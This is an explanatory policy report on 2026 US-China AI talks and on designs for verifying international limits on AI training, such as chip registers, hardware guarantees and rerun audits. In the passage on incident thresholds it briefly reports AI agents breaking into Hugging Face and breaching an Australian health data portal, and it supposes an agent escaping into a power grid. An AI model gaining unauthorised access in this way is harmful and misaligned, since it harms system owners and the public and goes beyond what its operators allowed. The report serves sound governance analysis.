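The two texts agree closely on substance. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps "artificial intelligence" throughout. For now the difference is only in wording, because the Trump administration uses the new term for all AI. It could matter if a later American government used the term in its usual, narrower sense and concluded that the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary AI system.

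Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said of the two countries' AI work, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out more specific aims for the dialogue, none of which concerned chips. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

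### Whether the leaders agreed on guardrails

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told reporters in Washington the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He did not describe the guardrails or say when officials would negotiate them. Bessent had told CNBC that the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

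The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The published summary presents this as Xi's appeal to Trump and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The White House had not released its own readout when Singapore's main news outlets reported on the meeting.

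These accounts show at most that Trump says the two governments intend to agree on minimum guardrails, not that they have done so. Bessent's version would be a real step beyond the 2024 statement, which called for prudence in developing military AI but promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. However, a promise on major military operations would need a definition of those operations and some way to check compliance. It would also require little change from either government at first, since neither wants to lose control of its own forces.

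It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. The Korea Times read the September text as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that meeting counted, the dialogue kept to its timetable without technical officials comparing any test results.

### What an incident channel needs

Neither September text defines an incident. Ben Berkowitz of Axios noted this on the day of the announcement and added that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

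Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thinks the US and Chinese governments must first require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, because neither government can warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They probably also need technical staff to work on this, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.

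A warning can fail at any stage. If companies reported 80 per cent of serious incidents, officials passed on 70 per cent of those reports, and 90 per cent of the messages reached the right person in time, only about half of serious incidents would produce a useful warning. A better telephone line would improve only the last figure.

The experts also differ about what would trigger a notice. Triolo expects one if an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects notices to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. This would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. An OpenAI agent also breached a government health data portal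 in Australia, which might not produce a notice under either test because Australia is outside both countries. Third countries would need a wider agreement to be sure of hearing about such cases.

A lower threshold would produce more warnings, but also more false alarms, and it would expose more company secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. A company might also report less to its own government if it expected the details to reach a foreign rival.

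Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction affects when a government would contact the other side. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that it would suffer 10 units if the other side found the damage and took it for an attack. The government should give a warning if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of such a mistake. The chance would easily exceed that level if an agent escaped into a foreign power grid, but not if an accident stayed inside a laboratory, so governments would probably keep quiet about the accidents that researchers could learn most from. After a deliberate attack, a wrongly suspected government could still use the channel to deny involvement quickly.

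Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, both countries are cautious because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

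### Should chips and AI safety be linked?

The argument for keeping chips out of the AI talks is that a modest channel can then survive disputes over chips. Both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, whatever they think of each other's export rules. A warning is also most useful when relations are bad, which is when a channel that depended on chip sales would be likely to close. The National Academies similarly urged Washington to keep political sanctions out of CoCom.

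Events in November give this argument some support. The data-centre rule angered Beijing, yet Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety three days later. But nobody has reported any use of the channel, so its resilience is untested. China has also cut off talks over unrelated disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled military talks with the United States and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China could likewise close the AI channel over chip controls, even if the United States keeps chips off the agenda.

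Supporters of linkage can reply that, without it, Washington has little to offer in return for any commitment more demanding than a warning. China wants advanced chips, or at least an end to new restrictions on them. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, said the United States appeared to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). If the Chinese government shared this view, it would have little reason to accept a cap on training, which might keep China in second place permanently.

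Bessent's explanation of the talks suggests that such a trade is unlikely for now. He said in May that the two countries could discuss AI because the United States was in the lead, and that they would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*). On that view, selling China the best chips would weaken the US lead that makes the talks possible. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an influential conservative think tank, likewise advised Trump before the September summit to avoid strategic concessions.

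It is also unclear how much China would concede in exchange for chips. Beijing's advice against buying the H20 suggests it may value self-sufficiency above an American product that Washington can cut off. Better chips might interest it more, but would raise the same worry about dependence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an incident channel is worth 1 a year to each country. In a second deal, China gets chips and the United States gets a Chinese limit on training. Each concession is worth 5 to the country that receives it and is a loss of 3 to the country that makes it, so both gain 2, but neither would make its concession for nothing. Suppose also that a channel on its own has a 95 per cent chance of working in a given year, and that anything that depends on chip sales has a 70 per cent chance.

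| Arrangement | Expected yearly value to each country |
|---|---|
| Incident channel only | 0.95 |
| Channel, chips and training limit in one package | 2.10 |
| Separate channel, with chips exchanged for the training limit | 2.35 |

Linkage works well here, but the two countries do best if they keep the warning channel out of the bargain. The argument for separation applies only to the channel and does not rule out exchanging chips for restraint in another agreement. An objection that is harder to answer is that chips keep working after delivery, whereas China could end its restraint the next day. Small, regular deliveries would reduce that risk, just as two-month suspensions limit what either side can lose from the trade truce.

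### Dependence on two leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". In May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs similarly described the relationship as "anchored by presidential engagement". This has advantages, because two leaders who meet several times a year can quickly settle what their ministries would argue over for months. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit also says Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line officials in Washington.

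Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver on his promises. This matters most for chips, because Congress can restrict sales by law whatever a president has promised. An offer of chips in exchange for restraint would therefore need support in Congress before China could rely on it. An incident channel would need that support only if it required new reporting duties for American companies.

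Trump's own officials can also act against the spirit of a summit. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside him in Shenzhen, and their departments had helped draft the restrictions Beijing was protesting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Officials below the leaders have begun to take on some of the work of the trade track. A joint Board of Trade, which the leaders agreed on in May, first met by video on 13 November and is to have a working group on agriculture. No comparable group of named officials is publicly known to run the AI channel. The Geneva talks also lacked one, and they lapsed after a single meeting and a change of president. The AI channel could lapse in the same way when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

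The leaders expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. It would be their fourth meeting of the year and the last one planned before the tariff truce expires on 10 January. Negotiators are already working on another extension. If they fail, China's suspension of its minerals ban will last 17 days beyond the truce, which would give the two governments a little time to repair the deal.

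## Proposed agreements and engineering studies: which tasks need a standing body

Limits on AI training would need far more checking than the US-China trade truce does. Several researchers have drafted agreements that specify who would do the checking, and engineers have begun to study how much of it is possible now.

### Three designs

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers argue that rushing to build superintelligence could end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations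 to train. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

Cullen O'Keefe proposed a smaller start in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own leading AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. O'Keefe describes commitments more than institutions, so members could begin with national regulators and aligned licences.

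*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government's rules and enforcement meet an agreed standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee their airlines. The proposal excludes military AI.

| | MIRI draft | Chips for Peace | Jurisdictional certification |
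|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States and allies first | Any state that meets the standard |
| What members limit | Size of training runs, large groups of chips, some research | Risky development and use, under national rules | Civilian AI, under national rules that meet the standard |
| Chip access | Normally approved for members and refused to outsiders | Export controls on outsiders | Members may refuse chips to uncertified countries, and goods made with AI from them |
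| Permanent body | Council and a large technical body | None required at the start | An organisation that sets standards and certifies states |

All three proposals reserve chips for those who accept the rules, as in Nordhaus's club. The MIRI draft offers China the most, since China could normally buy American chips as long as it accepted monitoring. A state that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large groups of chips and its chipmaking tools.

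The two founders would have a veto on almost everything. Members would need both founders' consent to sell chipmaking tools, even to each other, so ASML could not ship a machine to a South Korean plant if Beijing objected. Scher and colleagues expect that states with leverage over AI may join the council later, but the draft does not guarantee the Netherlands a seat. The Dutch government already calls American control over ASML's sales to China unacceptable, so it would be very unlikely to accept Chinese control over the company's sales to South Korea.

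Consensus also weakens enforcement. The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council votes to stop it, but the draft requires the whole council to approve, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A ruling that either had broken the agreement would apparently need the accused country's own vote. Each would still receive all of the technical body's data, run its own intelligence and be free to retaliate. So even with the largest permanent body of the three designs, the agreement between its two main members would have to be self-enforcing.

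### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs keep chips busy only part of the time, and Scher and colleagues treat 50 per cent utilisation as realistic but optimistic. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip would therefore perform

989 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.85 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁴ by this number gives 260 chips. With 8-bit numbers an H100 works about twice as fast, so 130 would be enough.

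Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which, including MIRI's, give a figure. Of the other three, one sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The power figures below assume about one kilowatt per chip, including the equipment around it.

| Ban on runs above | H100s needed for 90 days | Power needed |
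|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 130 to 260 | 0.13 to 0.26 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,300 to 2,600 | 1.3 to 2.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | 130,000 to 260,000 | 130 to 260 megawatts |

A ban at 10²⁷ covers some of the largest buildings in the industry, while a ban at 10²⁴ also covers equipment that would fit into two or three shipping containers. The lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is far harder to police.

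The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that takes 260 chips today would take 87 next year, 29 in two years and about 10 in three years, fewer than the 16 the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. This trend is their main reason for restricting research, the part of the draft that many scientists would find hardest to accept.

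Missing one training run at the limit would not be a disaster in itself. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. A hidden site that trains a model far past the limit is a greater worry. With 10,000 H100s, a state could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days and 38 times as many in 90 days.

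### Counting chips and registering their owners

Governments could start counting AI chips at the factory fairly soon. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would record each processor and memory stack where it is made, then follow them through packaging and assembly to a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as of April 2026, treats monitoring chip plants and limiting their equipment as usable now, though its ratings are one author's reading of the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of the problem is technically solvable because governments could stop production at a handful of plants if tracking failed.

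National agencies could do much of this and compare their results. Each AI processor needs a known number of memory stacks, so Taiwan's count of processors should be consistent with the South Korean and American counts of memory stacks. If Taiwan reported a million processors with six stacks each, and the memory makers reported seven million stacks, someone would have to explain the extra million. Chinese plants would be harder to check because Huawei's suppliers are expanding and no foreign agency sees their production records. Other states would therefore want their own inspectors at the plant gates.

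Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem for a chip agreement, and Scher and colleagues suggest solving it with an arrangement like the one used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

The next task is to record who owns the chips and where they are. Under the MIRI draft, each member would file a register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and Thiergart thought an ownership and location register could be ready in less than a year. Inspectors would visit the listed sites and look for a random sample of serial numbers. States could also review one another's registers, as members of the Financial Action Task Force review one another's rules against money laundering.

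Chips might eventually report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer that comes back within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version secure against a determined state was at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected the work to take another two to five years.

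### Chips that nobody has declared

A register of new chips does not cover those already sold. Of 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.1 million were somewhere in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of them to specific sites, although it was looking only for large sites.

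Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how well governments now monitor chips. Epoch AI's highest estimate for China is more than five times its lowest, and even the lowest is over a thousand times what one run at the MIRI limit needs. This smuggling occurred under a system that mostly checks buyers before a sale and rarely checks the chips afterwards, so it is a poor guide to how a full register would perform. But it suggests that any register would start with many chips missing.

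Satellites can find some of the missing sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. An owner trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

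For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. The two approaches work best together, because each chip recorded at the factory is one fewer to look for later. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cover controlling known chips in more detail than finding hidden ones.

The United States and China don't need a common body to search for hidden data centres, because both have satellites and informants and would trust their own more than anyone else's. Smaller members would have to take their word. If Washington accused China of hiding a data centre, the Dutch government would have to decide whether to stop selling chipmaking machines based on American photographs, and Washington might withhold the best ones to avoid revealing what its satellites can see. The IAEA has helped with this problem by taking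 intelligence from its members and asking for access to the site, as it did in North Korea.

Informants are easier for individual states to handle without a standing body. A scientist who reports a secret project cannot rely on protection from the government that runs it, so under the MIRI draft, other members would offer asylum.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. The simplest method is to switch the chips off and keep watching them. This is reliable but wastes the chips, so researchers have looked for ways to let permitted work continue.

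One way is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart found this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code. It may not work for long, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

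Software classifiers can also guess what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

A more thorough check is to repeat some of it:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model and records which data came next.
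2. The operator gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, so that nobody can alter it later without being noticed.
3. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random, start from one saved snapshot and repeat the training to the next.
4. If the result does not match, the log is false or the equipment did something else.

The log has to cover nearly all of the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations with 2.6 per cent of its computing over 90 days, so inspectors who accounted for 95 per cent of its work could miss such a run. If the operator filled that 2.6 per cent with false entries, inspectors would have to rerun 114 equal stretches of logged work, chosen at random, for a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one false entry. That is feasible for one site, although the protocols are still experimental and nobody has proved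 them secure.

Finding a place to repeat the training is harder. The code, data and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and some will be military. China would not send them to an American laboratory, and the United States would not accept a Chinese laboratory's assurance that everything matched. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a data centre that both sides trust to keep the secrets and report the result honestly, which they call "a tall order". National agencies cannot exchange results instead, because neither side believes the other's.

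The approach also assumes that training is the dangerous step. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence. Someone would have to repeat that judgement for every new generation of models. Once models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what the models do as well as how developers train them, and Scher and colleagues warn that this could be much harder or even impossible.

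### Hardware guarantees

Some engineers hope that chips themselves could do most of this checking. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the subject of the series by Aarne and Petrie. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a small secure processor next to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering.
2. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can count operations and control which other chips it connects to.
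3. The secure processor signs a record of what it has seen with a secret key. A foreign government can check the signature without seeing the model or the data.
4. The chip runs on a licence that expires. If the governments that issue licences do not renew it, the chip slows down or stops.
5. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its key or permanently disables the chip.

Parts of the sealed device already exist. Nvidia's H100 has built-in counters, a secret key and a protected mode that can prove which software the chip is running. But Nvidia designed these features for customers who share a cloud, and the features don't protect the chip from an owner with a laboratory. As of April 2026, the protected mode also did not work across many chips at once, which any large training run requires. Engineers had not built a full version of the device and tested it against attacks, and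 nobody had published how much it would slow the chip.

Estimates of the time required vary because they cover different things. Scher and Thiergart thought a sealed add-on that only reports location might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. For new chips that can do more than report location, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 18 months to four years of development and four more years before they are widespread. If work had begun in earnest in April 2026, such chips would be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034. By the paper's rough estimate, suppliers could lose the ability to insist on such features by 2032, or by 2036 at the latest, because chipmaking could have spread to enough other countries.

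The protection does not have to be perfect. A state with the best laboratories could probably defeat it on a few chips, but opening thousands one by one would be very expensive and would leave damage for inspectors to find. A hidden flaw in the design is more dangerous because it would affect every chip at once. China and the United States would each suspect the other's designs of containing one. Open designs would help, and so would taking apart chips that the other side had picked at random, but both sides would have to accept the results.

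The licence also raises a political problem. If every government had to approve a renewal, any one of them could shut down the others' data centres by doing nothing. If a majority were enough, then in a group of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China, the four allies could outvote China every time. Researchers have suggested both rules but have not worked out either in detail.

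### Changing the limits and judging violations

Limits on compute go out of date quickly. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could reach the same ability with a twenty-seventh of the computing after three years, which is how long an addition to the Wassenaar list can take. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council could also cap yearly chip production, which would help with the problem in Gan's model that growing stocks leave less time to respond to a breach.

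Members could manage without such an official if they agreed on a formula in advance, such as cutting the limit by a set proportion every year unless all members voted to keep it. The limit would then fall even if members disagreed. A formula would work poorly when there were sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven on its own. To respond to advances of that size, governments would need scientists who could meet within days, though those scientists could work for national AI institutes.

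Judging violations is mostly a political task. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and two foreign ministries could follow the same timetable without any staff between them. Speed matters because, as in the repeated game, slow discovery makes cheating more attractive. A larger group needs more than a timetable, because its members must agree on what happened before they can punish a violation together by withholding chips, and a supplier that stands to lose sales has a reason to doubt the evidence.

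| Task | Readiness | Could national agencies do it and exchange results? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory | Usable now in its basic form | Yes among allied suppliers; Chinese plants would need foreign inspectors |
| Registering owners and locations | Less than a year for a register; longer for secure tracking by the chips themselves | Yes, with visits to check samples |
| Finding undeclared data centres | Fairly good above 10,000 chips if nobody hides them | Yes for states with good intelligence; others depend on them |
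| Checking how chips are used | Inspectors now; repeated training and sealed devices need development | Only if the governments already trust each other |
| Updating limits | No technical obstacle | Yes, by formula or regular meetings |
| Judging violations | Depends on the evidence | Yes between two states; with difficulty in a larger group |

### A permanent body under another name

Rivals have inspected each other before without an international agency. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own officials to each other's sites for 13 years and could scan large vehicles as they left certain factories. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres in the same way. Mutual inspection becomes cumbersome with more members. Two states need two inspection arrangements, but ten states that each insisted on inspecting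 the other nine would need 90. A single shared team would need ten, one for each state.

The missile inspectors also had an easier job, because they could count missiles or weigh a truck without learning how to build the weapon. Anyone who repeats part of a training run handles the code and the model itself. This access is the strongest reason for a common examiner, even in an agreement with only two members.

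Critics can fairly object that any such examiner is itself a permanent body. A trusted data centre would need guards, engineers, a budget and a director whom both sides accept. It would also have to operate all the time, since a cheat could wait until it closed. Governments could limit its power by lending it their own staff, placing it under an existing organisation and letting it report only whether a log matched. But if members agreed to treat its answer as settling the facts, they would be delegating a decision to it, and it would meet the definition of a permanent body used here.

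The objection has less force for the other tasks. Governments can count chips, keep registers and adjust limits with regular meetings and at most a small secretariat, which would be enough for joint export controls or an agreement to report large data centres. But until sealed devices work, a cap on training agreed between rivals needs either a common examiner or foreign inspectors with very intrusive access. Even once they work, someone both sides trust would have to certify the devices and renew the licences.
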